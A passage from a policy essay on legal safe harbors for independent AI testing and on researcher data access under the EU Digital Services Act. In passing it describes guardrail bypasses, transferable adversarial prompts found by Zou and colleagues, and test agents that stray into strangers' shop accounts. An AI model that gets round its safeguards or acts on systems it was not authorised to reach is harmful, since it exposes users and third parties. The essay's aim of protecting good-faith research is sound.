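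Vetting also takes money and staff time. Longpre and colleagues suggested that OpenAI may not have replied to some applicants partly because it had a backlog and too few staff. Reviewing accounts after a suspension would take less work than reading every proposal, because the company would examine only registered accounts that its detectors had flagged. It would still have to deal with forged affiliations and pay for independent reviewers. OpenAI or Google could manage those costs, but they might be a serious burden for a small developer.

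The charge of favouritism is harder to assess without admission figures. OpenAI says it wants "clear, objective criteria" and does not want to decide arbitrarily who gets access. Identity checks fit that aim, but judging whether an applicant can strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem leaves much more to the company's discretion. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, objected that Anthropic had not offered even a limited release for independent evaluation. She said in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that this left experts less able to check the company's claims about the model's abilities. Companies have since given inside access to some assessors they chose themselves.

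The exclusion of journalists and artists is easier to see because it follows from the published rules. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme may reject organisations whose main business isn't defence against attacks, and it has no category for a reporter investigating bias or an illustrator looking for copied images. They can buy ordinary accounts, but they test without protection.

Researchers in poorer countries face further obstacles. Anthropic requires individual applicants to have a paid plan, and it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. A government's behaviour could therefore weaken a careful laboratory's application. To make their own design more international, Longpre and colleagues recommended that recognised institutions include major universities abroad and Masakhane, a research community for African languages.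 Grace might qualify through Masakhane even if her university did not.

Governments can also overrule a company's choices. In June 2026 an American order effectively barred people who weren't US nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). A claim that users could bypass the models' guardrails had helped prompt the restrictions, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. Anthropic later announced that the controls had ended and restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. No technical safe harbor could have prevented the interruption, and testers now have a new reason to hesitate before reporting a weak safeguard, since doing so could lead to colleagues abroad losing access.

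Companies could exclude fewer unaffiliated researchers by using methods they already have. OpenAI and Anthropic both verify individuals for the lowest level of their cybersecurity programmes. They could let a journalist or artist register a study with the same proof of identity, and offer the same right of appeal, without requiring a university to vouch for the applicant.

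## Deciding what counts as good-faith research

Companies can check who a tester is, but that doesn't establish good faith, since even a verified journalist may have bad intentions and valuable work may come from anonymous testers. Safe harbors therefore depend on how good-faith research is defined and who applies the definition.

The most influential definition of good-faith research comes from copyright law. The Register of Copyrights recommended it in October 2021 for the Section 1201 exemption on security research. Federal prosecutors have applied it to hacking cases since May 2022 under the U.S. Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the part of its manual that covers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Most later definitions, including those for AI, adapt its wording.

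### Purpose, manner and use of results

The definition requires the researcher's purpose to be "solely" the good-faith testing, investigation or correction of "a security flaw or vulnerability". This is partly circular, since it uses "good-faith" to define good faith. Read literally, "solely" would exclude a journalist who wants a story or a tester who hopes for a bounty.

The researcher must also work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". This condition concerns how the researcher planned the test rather than whether it caused harm, so a careful tester who accidentally crashes a service may still qualify. Embarrassing a company isn't obviously harm of this kind. However, IBM (2025) copied most of this wording into its safe harbor policy and added harm to IBM, which could give its lawyers an argument against a researcher whose findings drive away customers.

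Finally, the researcher must use the results "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of devices or services, or of the people who use them. The word "primarily" allows side benefits, such as earning a doctorate.

Under U.S. Department of Justice policy, prosecutors should drop a case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was good-faith research and that the defendant intended it to be. Claiming to do research is "not a free pass", according to *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*. The department's example of bad faith is looking for security holes in order to extort the owner. The policy guides prosecutors and gives defendants no right they can enforce in court.

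The 2024 safe-harbor paper by Longpre and colleagues extended the definition beyond security to include any attempt to produce unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally disallows. Usage policies are an incomplete guide to flaws, however, because companies write them to control customers. They forbid users to ask for hate speech, but they don't list every way a model can fail a user who asks an innocent question, such as by giving women worse medical advice. Longpre and colleagues avoided this gap elsewhere in the paper by asking companies to protect research into "any system flaws".

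HackerOne's 2026 text for AI research drops "solely" but still has two weak points. First, it extends to any "unintended outcome", so a company that deliberately built a chatbot to keep lonely people talking could say that the outcome was intended, and the researcher would have to argue that it was a flaw anyway. Second, researchers must use their findings primarily for the security or safety of the AI system or its users. Many people harmed by AI systems never use them, such as an artist whose drawings a generator copies or a job applicant rejected by an employer's software. A strict reader could exclude research done for their benefit.

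Conditions on how research is done can also cause problems when companies borrow them from software security. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists. That makes sense for a database vulnerability, because opening one customer's record is enough to prove it. But Grace, the student in Nairobi, would learn little from one dangerous answer in Swahili. She needs thousands of answers to show that the chatbot is worse in Swahili than in English.

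### Who decides

The company whose system was tested can decide fastest whether the research was in good faith, but it is also the least impartial judge. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic kept this decision at their "sole discretion." A company can see its own logs and may understand a test better than an outsider would. But a company angry about a finding can decide that the research was in bad faith, so its promise of safe harbor is least reliable when the researcher most needs it.

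HackerOne advises the company and the researcher to try to agree, and to consult established best practices if they can't. This works better for software than for AI, where a company and a researcher who disagree about a test are likely to disagree about best practice too. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers' expectations varied widely, including on which forms of red teaming were acceptable, whether to warn a company before publication and whether to release the prompts.

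An independent reviewer could settle a dispute over an account in weeks. The decision would bind the company only if the company had agreed to that in advance. It would not bind prosecutors or other parties who wanted to sue. The company should not choose the reviewer alone, for the same reason it should not choose its own auditor.

Courts are the most independent option for deciding whether research was done in good faith, but also the slowest. Alex Abdo and his co-authors at the Knight First Amendment Institute left the decision to courts in their 2022 proposal on social media research. They expected that platforms would challenge some projects informally before suing, and that some researchers would defend their work at that stage to avoid a lawsuit. A student may instead abandon a project that a judge would have protected.

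### Whether bad actors could hide behind research

Companies have a good reason to worry that criminals will call themselves researchers. Abdo and his co-authors argued that a safe harbor tied to conduct would not help them. Their argument has four premises:

1. The law protects projects that meet stated conditions, so a person gets no protection merely for being a professor or a journalist.
2. Misuse breaks those conditions. Under their draft bill, a project must aim to inform the public about matters of public concern, and researchers may use the information they collect for nothing else. They must also protect users' privacy and avoid placing a material burden on the platform.
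3. Researchers who face a lawsuit must prove that they met the conditions, so a false claim to be doing research won't save them.
4. Platforms keep their existing tools against everybody else, including technical barriers and lawsuits.

It follows that malicious users would be as exposed with the safe harbor as without it.

This is convincing for the collection of public posts. The second premise is weaker for AI, because a test's output can itself be dangerous. An honest researcher could meet every condition and still publish a method that someone else, whom the conditions don't bind, uses to get instructions for a weapon.

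Opponents can also object that the harm may happen before anyone judges the research, and a court that later rules against a false researcher can't get the data back. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to allow public-interest research in its terms of service. Facebook considered the request for months and refused, saying that it could not distinguish good-faith from bad-faith uses of the same tools. It had reason to worry, because in the Cambridge Analytica scandal an academic had gathered Facebook users' data through an app billed as research, and the data went to a political consultancy.

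The Knight First Amendment Institute replied that the law already distinguishes good uses of sensitive data from bad ones. American health privacy law lets researchers study medical records, mostly with patients' consent but sometimes without it, and EU data protection law makes allowances for research. The medical example supports the proposal less than it seems to, because researchers generally need a board's approval before they can study identifiable records without consent, and Abdo and his co-authors wanted to avoid advance approval.

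A better reply is that lawsuits come after the harm, with or without a safe harbor. Filters and suspensions can stop harm in time, and a legal safe harbor leaves both in place. The objection is much stronger against a technical safe harbor, under which a company might keep open an account it would otherwise have closed. That justifies requiring registration or outside review for protected accounts, but not for protection from lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues added that doing nothing also does harm, because rules against testing discourage honest people from investigating weaknesses that malicious users are already exploiting.

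### Tests for a lawsuit or a competitor

An illustrator might prompt an image generator until it reproduces her drawings, and then sue its owner. Longpre and colleagues counted copyright infringement among the harms that outsiders should be free to investigate, and her prompts might be identical to an academic's. But she wants damages, so she would probably fail the Justice Department's condition about the researcher's purpose. Under the Knight Institute's draft, a newspaper could test a system and publish what it found, but it might lose its protection if it gave the same outputs to its lawyers, because it would then be using them for something other than informing the public.

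HackerOne's wording is more favorable to the illustrator because it requires only that the results be used mainly for safety. However, its examples of possible bad faith include withholding findings until someone pays. If she offered to settle before publication, that could look like bad faith, even though she would be asking for payment for past copying, not for keeping quiet.

People who expect to sue an AI company can also get evidence by asking a court to order the company to hand over records, but they often need to run tests first to learn whether they have a case. A company could reasonably exclude them from a safe harbor for researchers. Treating their ordinary prompts as hacking, as OpenAI did in its defence against The New York Times, would be much harder to justify.

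A competitor that copies a model's answers while claiming to evaluate it is easier to judge in principle, since even HackerOne's broad definition may exclude such copying. But the copying is hard to prove. An evaluator and a copier may both send 100,000 varied prompts and store every answer, and the company may not learn which is which until a rival product appears. The company could ask testers who need very large samples to state in advance how they will use the answers and when they will delete them.

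A competitor's motive alone should not decide whether its research counts as good faith. A rival's safety team might find a serious flaw, report it properly and also be pleased that it embarrassed the developer. A definition that includes the word "solely" could exclude that research, even though it would protect users just as well.

### Agents that reach other people's systems

An AI agent can act on websites and accounts, so a test of one company's agent may reach another company's computers. Suppose a tester asks a shopping agent to change an order, to see whether it respects limits, and the agent gets into a stranger's account at an online shop. The agent's developer may have authorised the test of its own system, but it could not authorise access to the shop's systems.

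The shop could sue, and the Justice Department's policy lists accessing a stranger's account as an example of conduct that prosecutors may charge. But prosecutors would have to prove that the tester knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A tester who was surprised by what the agent did could reasonably say they didn't know, at least the first time. That defence is much weaker if they repeat the test after seeing what the agent does.

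Testers can follow the condition on manner by building an imitation shop, or by using only accounts they own and systems whose owners have agreed to the test. However, an agent may behave differently in an imitation shop, and finding out how it behaves on the real internet may require permission from many businesses that have never heard of the study.

### When to publish

The duties to tell the company about a flaw and wait for a fix come from companies' vulnerability disclosure policies, not from the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research. A researcher who publishes early could therefore meet the department's definition and still lose a company's promise not to sue.

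The usual 90-day delay between reporting a flaw to the company and publishing it is a compromise. It gives the company time to fix the flaw before attackers can use the published method against its customers, and the deadline gives the company a reason not to ignore the problem.

The Hacking Policy Council argued in 2023 that the same norms should "eventually apply to AI misalignment disclosures". They already fit some flaws. If a prompt makes an assistant send a user's private files to strangers, the company may be able to block the prompt quickly, and publishing it before then would mostly help thieves.

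Many flaws in model behaviour have no clear repair date, because further training may make a harmful answer rarer without eliminating it. If the company replaces the model on day 60 of a 90-day wait, the researcher may end up publishing about a product that no longer exists. A developer that has released a model's weights can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, however long the researcher waits.

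Delaying publication may also do more harm than publishing immediately. An attacker gains little from learning that a chatbot gives bad advice about self-harm in Swahili, but a parent or doctor in Nairobi could act on that information the same day. A warning about false answers on voting rules would be of little use if the 90-day wait ended after the election.

Companies could set the delay according to what a reader could do with the publication. Researchers could report almost immediately that a harmful behaviour exists and how often it occurs, while holding back any prompt or method that would help someone cause harm. A researcher who published early but withheld those details would have a strong claim to good faith, unlike one who released a working attack on people's email without warning the company. Some cases would remain difficult, because a skilled attacker can learn where to look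 even from a general description.

Waiting to publish is more complicated when several companies' models share a flaw. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that hostile prompts developed on downloadable models also worked on several companies' chatbots. They told the companies before publishing. If they had told only one company, its fix or announcement could have alerted attackers to a weakness the others didn't know they had.

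Researchers who know that other companies' models share a flaw should normally tell those companies before publishing, though a researcher who doesn't know this has done nothing wrong by telling only one. Reporting to every affected company is also in the researcher's interest, because each company that adopts HackerOne's text protects only research "reported to us". Contacting them all can become an unreasonable burden if a flaw affects dozens of models, including some whose developers have no channel for reports. In software security, coordination centres such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University can pass one report to many companies. AI researchers need a similar service that also accepts reports of harmful model behaviour.

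### Testing for illegal images

In the hardest case, the test itself may be a crime. A child protection charity might want to test whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material. If the safeguards fail, the charity has created that material. Even if the charity means well, no company can exempt it from criminal law.

Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse was already illegal under British law before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, according to the UK Government's factsheet on the act. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds such material online and gets it removed, assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. Yet the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether their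 models could produce this material, or faced significant legal risk if they did, so developers could not check whether their safeguards worked.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they check whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or can be used to create it. The defence can cover many offences, including those on extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults.

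The act became law on 29 April 2026 and section 111 took effect on 29 June, but the section only gives ministers the power to make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. A tester has no defence under it until ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

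MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) named the IWF as an example of an organisation that ministers could approve, so outsiders as well as developers may benefit. The British approach is the opposite of the Knight Institute's design, because it makes protection depend on who the tester is and on permission in advance. It is better for this material because the images can harm real children whose likenesses they use, and a court can't undo that harm by later finding that the tester was dishonest. The drawback is that ministers choose the testers, so a journalist investigating a model that the government uses may find it hard to get approval.

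The same act makes it an offence to make or possess an image generator adapted to produce abuse material, although the offence did not take effect with the testing power in June. People have a defence if they can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A charity might qualify, but it would be relying on a court to agree after prosecutors had charged it.

United States law is less clear about which images are illegal. The Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on virtual child pornography in 2002, and *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) discusses the constitutional limits on prosecuting computer-generated material. A federal statute, section 1466A, covers computer-generated images if they are legally obscene, according to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*. Testers can't know before generating an image whether it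 will meet that standard.

Arkansas and some other states have exempted adversarial testing from their own laws on possessing child sexual abuse material, but a state can't protect anyone from federal charges. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Riana Pfefferkorn said that red teamers were working "with one hand tied behind their backs" and that she wanted Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor. In a later opinion article, summarized by Newser, she called for immediate hearings after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. She compared the delay to the years that security researchers had waited for the Justice Department's 2022 policy, which doesn't help here because it concerns hacking charges.

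Pfefferkorn's argument is mainly about companies that want to test their own models. A law written only for them would not protect an outside charity, so Congress would have to decide whether to cover independent testers and who should approve them.

Red teams may limit themselves to content and scenarios they can lawfully test, according to *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, a guide from the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse. A charity can do the same without waiting for Congress, but its results would be indirect, and a developer could answer that the charity had never shown the developer's model producing an illegal image.

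## Researcher data access under the EU Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, obliges the largest of these services to give researchers data, but contains no general permission to probe them. A safe harbor, by contrast, stops a company from punishing people who test its system without obliging the company to show them anything.

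A right to data can give researchers records that no outside test reveals. A video app's records, for example, might show how many 14-year-olds saw a dangerous video, how long they watched, and whether the company's engineers had tried a version of the app that showed it to fewer of them. But the company supplies this evidence about itself, so researchers still need an independent way to check that nothing is missing.

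Before the DSA, researchers either depended on platforms' cooperation or risked legal retaliation, according to Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (2025). *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that platforms have also been restricting access for a newer reason, which is to keep competing AI developers from training on their data without permission.

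### Which services and which research

The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, once the European Commission has designated them as very large. About 25 services had been designated by September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a keynote by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. The list in *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) includes services run by Meta, Google, X, TikTok, AliExpress and Booking.com and, since August 2026, ChatGPT, which is listed as a search engine.

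A smaller platform has no duties under Article 40, however harmful it is, so companies have a reason to contest their designation. Amazon and Zalando lost such challenges in the EU's General Court and have appealed. The Commission dropped the designation of Stripchat, a porn site, so researchers lost their claim to its data.

The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, a broad term that covers the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The Commission rejected X's narrow interpretation of the term, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. Researchers can apply from anywhere, so her address would not exclude Grace, the student in Nairobi. But a study of how a service treats Swahili speakers in Kenya doesn't obviously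 concern a risk in the EU.

### Asking a platform for public data

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, describes two routes to data. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform for data that is publicly accessible there, such as public posts. The platform must give access without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time.

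Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to secure the data, and show that they need it for their research. They don't need a university post, so a nonprofit that monitors elections can qualify. The platform makes the initial decision, so it has much the same conflict of interest as an AI company judging whether a critic acted in good faith. But under the DSA, the Commission can fine a platform that wrongly rejects applicants.

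### An application for non-public data

Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see, and a national regulator decides who gets it. A successful applicant becomes a "vetted researcher" for one specific project. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 29 October 2025, according to *Technical conditions and procedures*, a notice from Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission.

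Suppose a psychologist at a Portuguese university wants to know whether Instagram recommends posts that encourage eating disorders to teenagers, and whether a safety feature reduced the problem. She could request records of which posts teenagers saw, the data used to personalise their recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. The regulation lists all three as examples of data researchers can request.

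Marta starts with the catalogue of available data that Meta, Instagram's owner, has to publish. The catalogue need not be complete, and she may ask for data it doesn't list. She then applies through the Commission's online portal. She has to show that:

- everyone on her team belongs to a research organisation, such as a university or a nonprofit institute whose main purpose is research
- the team is independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, and has disclosed who is funding it
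- the data are necessary and proportionate to the research
- the team can protect the data, and has a legal basis for using any personal information
- the team will publish its results free of charge.

Marta can apply to the Portuguese regulator, which would make an initial assessment, or straight to the Irish one. The Irish regulator decides either way, because Meta has its EU headquarters in Ireland. It then acts as an intermediary between her and Meta. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains this role.

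If the regulator approves, it sends Meta a "reasoned request" that sets when access must begin and end and how Meta must provide it. The regulator also publishes a summary so other researchers can see what kinds of data people have requested. The platform must comply within a reasonable period specified in the request, according to *Art. 40 DSA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the article.

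Meta can seek changes only by arguing that it doesn't have the data, or that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The regulator then considers whether Meta has supported its claim. If Meta claims a security or confidentiality risk, the regulator also considers how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards would prevent it.

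If Meta disagrees with the result, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator doesn't have to take part, but if it does, it may invite Marta to join. If the mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands. Either side may go to court at any stage.

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides whether to send a request | 80 working days from the application; longer in justified cases |
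| Platform seeks changes | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Regulator and platform appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

An application that used all of these periods in full would take nearly eight months, without any extension or court case.

The regulator also decides how Marta may handle the data. Meta might send less sensitive records to her directly. For teenagers' viewing histories, the regulator would probably require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where she can analyse the data but not take a copy. Its operator must give each researcher a separate login, keep records of access, and provide enough computing power for the project. Meta must supply the documents she needs to understand the data, such as codebooks. It can't restrict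 her use of standard analytical tools or make her delete data unless the request says so.

### Applications without approvals

National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects including illegal content, advertising and AI features. Regulators were still assessing the applications.

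In September Weller reported that regulators had approved none of the 49 applications. She described several rounds of questions before regulators would consider approval. Neither she nor the Commission said how many applications regulators had refused. By the time of her talk, the standard 80 working days had passed for all 49, even allowing for public holidays. Regulators had therefore extended the time or missed the limit for every application that had not been refused or withdrawn.

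Therefore, no study published by mid-September 2026 could have used data from this route, and none appears to have come out since. Some delay was likely while regulators handled their first cases. But nobody has yet tested whether a platform will hand over embarrassing internal records when a regulator tells it to, which is the most important part of the law.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

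Most of the Commission's action has concerned public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Failures in researcher access accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). The Commission found that X had excluded eligible researchers, handled applications badly, set tight limits on the amount and duration of access, and used its contract to forbid researchers from collecting data themselves. Digital Watch reported that, under the decision, platforms may not use prices to restrict research or reject people because of their affiliation or location.

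In its action plan, X agreed to provide public data free of charge, process applications faster, and change its terms so that they no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until about mid-January 2027 to make these changes and must then submit an external audit. The European Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, considered the plan insufficient, particularly the audit measures. The Commission accepted it anyway in July 2026 after clarifying several points. In *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, Samuel (2026) called the outcome a victory for researchers but said its value depends on whether the remedies last.

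The Commission's decision may not stand, because X has asked the General Court to annul it. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case. The Commission said it would defend the fine.

The cases against Meta and TikTok are at an earlier stage. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that both had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data, often leaving them with incomplete or unreliable results. The companies can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, and neither appears to have been fined over researcher access. Meta has settled another part of its case, on users' reports and appeals, through the commitments described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Commission also accepted commitments from AliExpress as part of enforcing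 the duty to provide public data.

The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but an investigation can take two years, as the one into X did. That is too long for researchers who are refused access before an election.

### Democracy Reporting International's cases against X

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a nonprofit in Berlin, tried to get data faster by suing. On 4 February 2025, DRI and the Society for Civil Rights, a German legal group, sued X for data to study that month's German election. Less than 72 hours later, the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide access, according to Euronews (2025). But the court overturned the order after hearing both sides, and X did not have to hand over any data, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*.

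The second case succeeded. On 17 February 2026, the Berlin Court of Appeal ordered X to give DRI access to its public data, without quotas, until 30 June. DRI wanted to study foreign interference and networks of automated accounts around Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election, according to *Data access under the DSA* by Hausfeld, the law firm that helped bring the case. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) described the ruling as consequential.

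The Berlin court recognised that DRI had an enforceable claim to the data, according to heise online's *Focus Hungary*, and heard the case in Germany although X has its EU base in Ireland. Researchers refused public data may therefore be able to sue in their own country without waiting for the Commission. However, Peers notes that the EU courts have not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA. A court in another country could rule differently, and a small nonprofit would have to risk the legal costs to find out.

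### Gaps in the data that platforms provide

Researchers who get access may still receive data that represents the service poorly. Bekavac and Palmieri tested the two most developed tools for public data, Meta's Content Library and TikTok's Research API. They ran controlled accounts during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German election, recorded every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed showed those accounts, and then looked for those posts in the two tools.

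On Instagram, 49% of the posts were missing because their accounts had too few followers to meet Meta's threshold. New material took up to four days to enter the tools, so researchers could never retrieve Stories that vanished after 24 hours. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. Some had already received millions of views. Collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts could use up Meta's limit of 1,000 queries a week.

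The tools also left out information about the posts they did return. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of data that its website sent to a user's browser, and Meta's supplied 100 of 236. These counts may overstate the loss, since some technical fields are probably useless. But the missing fields included moderation labels and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach, which researchers studying the platform's decisions would need most.

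The experiment covers two platforms and the feeds of a limited set of accounts, so its percentages don't describe all use of either service. But it shows that a company can approve every applicant and still supply data that favour the company. The researchers could detect this only because they had collected their own record of what users saw. X's promise to provide "appropriate volumes of data" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has defined "appropriate".

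### Privacy, secrecy and the cost of applying

During the drafting of the rules, platforms objected that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them negligently. Weller answered that the same companies regularly sell data. Bekavac and Palmieri made the same point about X, which had offered equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

That answer is convincing for public posts but much weaker for the data Marta wants, because a record of everything a teenager saw on Instagram can reveal an illness, and X was not selling anything comparable. A better answer for such data is that the regulator can keep it inside a secure environment and reject applicants who can't protect it. These safeguards reduce the risk, but a vetted researcher can still misuse what they see.

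The regulation is firmer about trade secrets. Under its preamble, commercial considerations are not automatic grounds for refusing access, although they can justify stricter security or confidentiality conditions. A company can't refuse researchers access to a harmful recommendation system merely because a competitor would like to see how it works. The conditions could still make research difficult, and Meta will always know more than the regulator about whether a claimed security risk is real.

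Before they apply, researchers also have to guess what records a company keeps, because the companies' data catalogues are, according to Weller, underdeveloped and highly superficial. The right to request unlisted data is useful mainly to people who already know how platforms work, such as former employees.

Data access requires work from both companies and researchers. Companies must maintain catalogues and prepare data, though the regulation lets them reuse documents they already have. Researchers must write data management plans, assess privacy risks, meet recognised security standards and submit a separate application for every platform. Weller said GESIS was offering advice on this. Even with free advice, a large university with its own data protection staff will find the work easier than a small research institute.

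Delay is harder to defend. An 80-day wait may be acceptable for Marta's research, which could take three years, but it is too long for someone who discovers a disinformation campaign a month before an election. The route for public data is supposed to serve urgent work, and the Hungarian case suggests that courts can make it do so. Non-public data has no comparable route, and even a perfectly run application could take months.

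The affiliation rule also means that a freelance journalist or an artist such as Reid Southen can't become a vetted researcher without joining a research organisation. The case for the rule is that an organisation can provide secure computers and answer for misconduct. This justifies strict control over people's private information, but some internal records contain none. A journalist with no institution could safely study a list of changes to a moderation system, yet the same rule applies.

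### Whether researchers can still be sued

Article 40 requires companies to provide data, but it contains no immunity from lawsuits, so it does not generally prevent them from suing people who collect data without their help. The nearest thing to a safe harbor is the Commission's finding that X broke the law by forbidding eligible researchers to scrape public data. If X sued an eligible researcher in the EU for breaking that ban, the finding would be a strong defence, because the DSA forbids national courts to contradict a Commission decision on the same matter.

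The protection is narrow and helps only people who meet the conditions for access to public data. The decision is addressed only to X, although other platforms can expect the Commission to interpret the law in the same way. The General Court may still annul the decision. Bekavac and Palmieri also note that X promised to remove a contractual prohibition but did not promise to grant a right to scrape, and that it might still use technical measures to block researchers.

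Removing the prohibition would still leave other legal claims available. X's US lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, for example, included claims besides breach of contract. Researchers who copy personal data must also comply with data protection law, whether or not the platform objects. A promise about scraping may not cover researchers who open accounts under false identities, as Bekavac and Palmieri did to find out what Meta and TikTok had left out of their data.

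## Extending data access duties to AI developers

The EU has already extended its data access duty to one AI developer. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and set a January 2027 deadline for meeting the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service in the Digital Services Act's top tier. The Commission does not appear to have designated another standalone chatbot since.

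AI features inside designated services can also fall under the DSA. The Commission was already investigating Grok, the chatbot on X, according to *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (The Irish Times, 2026). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, was already using vetted-researcher access to study whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites. But Weller reported later that month that regulators had approved no applications, so AlgorithmWatch was probably still waiting for data.

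### How much of ChatGPT the designation covers

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can answer prompts by searching the web. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Many ChatGPT conversations, however, involve no search.

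Those conversations may fall outside the law. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) gives the example of a local election, where a request for the candidates' names should be covered but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a broader reading, in which the chat function could be one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of its search engine. Even if it isn't, they argue, researchers could still ask about OpenAI's training and design choices, because these affect which sources ChatGPT selects and cites.

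The narrow reading would be hard to apply. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that ChatGPT automatically determines when a question needs a web search. Suppose Marta, the Portuguese psychologist, asks for records of what ChatGPT tells teenagers about extreme dieting. An answer based on web pages would be covered, but a nearly identical answer written without a search would not. Her sample would then depend on whether ChatGPT had searched the web, which has nothing to do with the danger to the teenager. The Commission could prevent this by stating before January that it regards chat as a related system.

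Marta would apply through the Irish regulator, as she would for Instagram's data. She could reasonably ask which sources ChatGPT cites to young users and what happened when OpenAI tested a new safety feature. Before the designation, Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* raised the possibility of requests for model data or information about training. Nobody knows yet whether a regulator would approve such a request. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes that proportionality, confidentiality and trade secrets limit what OpenAI must provide.

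The separate right to public data is much less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private. Researchers could collect the few that users have chosen to publish, along with public listings of customised chatbots.

Researchers will also get a public archive of advertisements. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 markets on 24 August. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which their products might be relevant. According to Olaizola Rosenblat, publishing these hints would show whether a company can ask for its ads to appear when a user describes symptoms of an illness. OpenAI might object that the DSA requires it to disclose only how ads target groups of people, whereas the hints describe conversations. She wants the Commission to issue guidelines on whether the hints must be disclosed.

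### What researchers can't learn from an ordinary account

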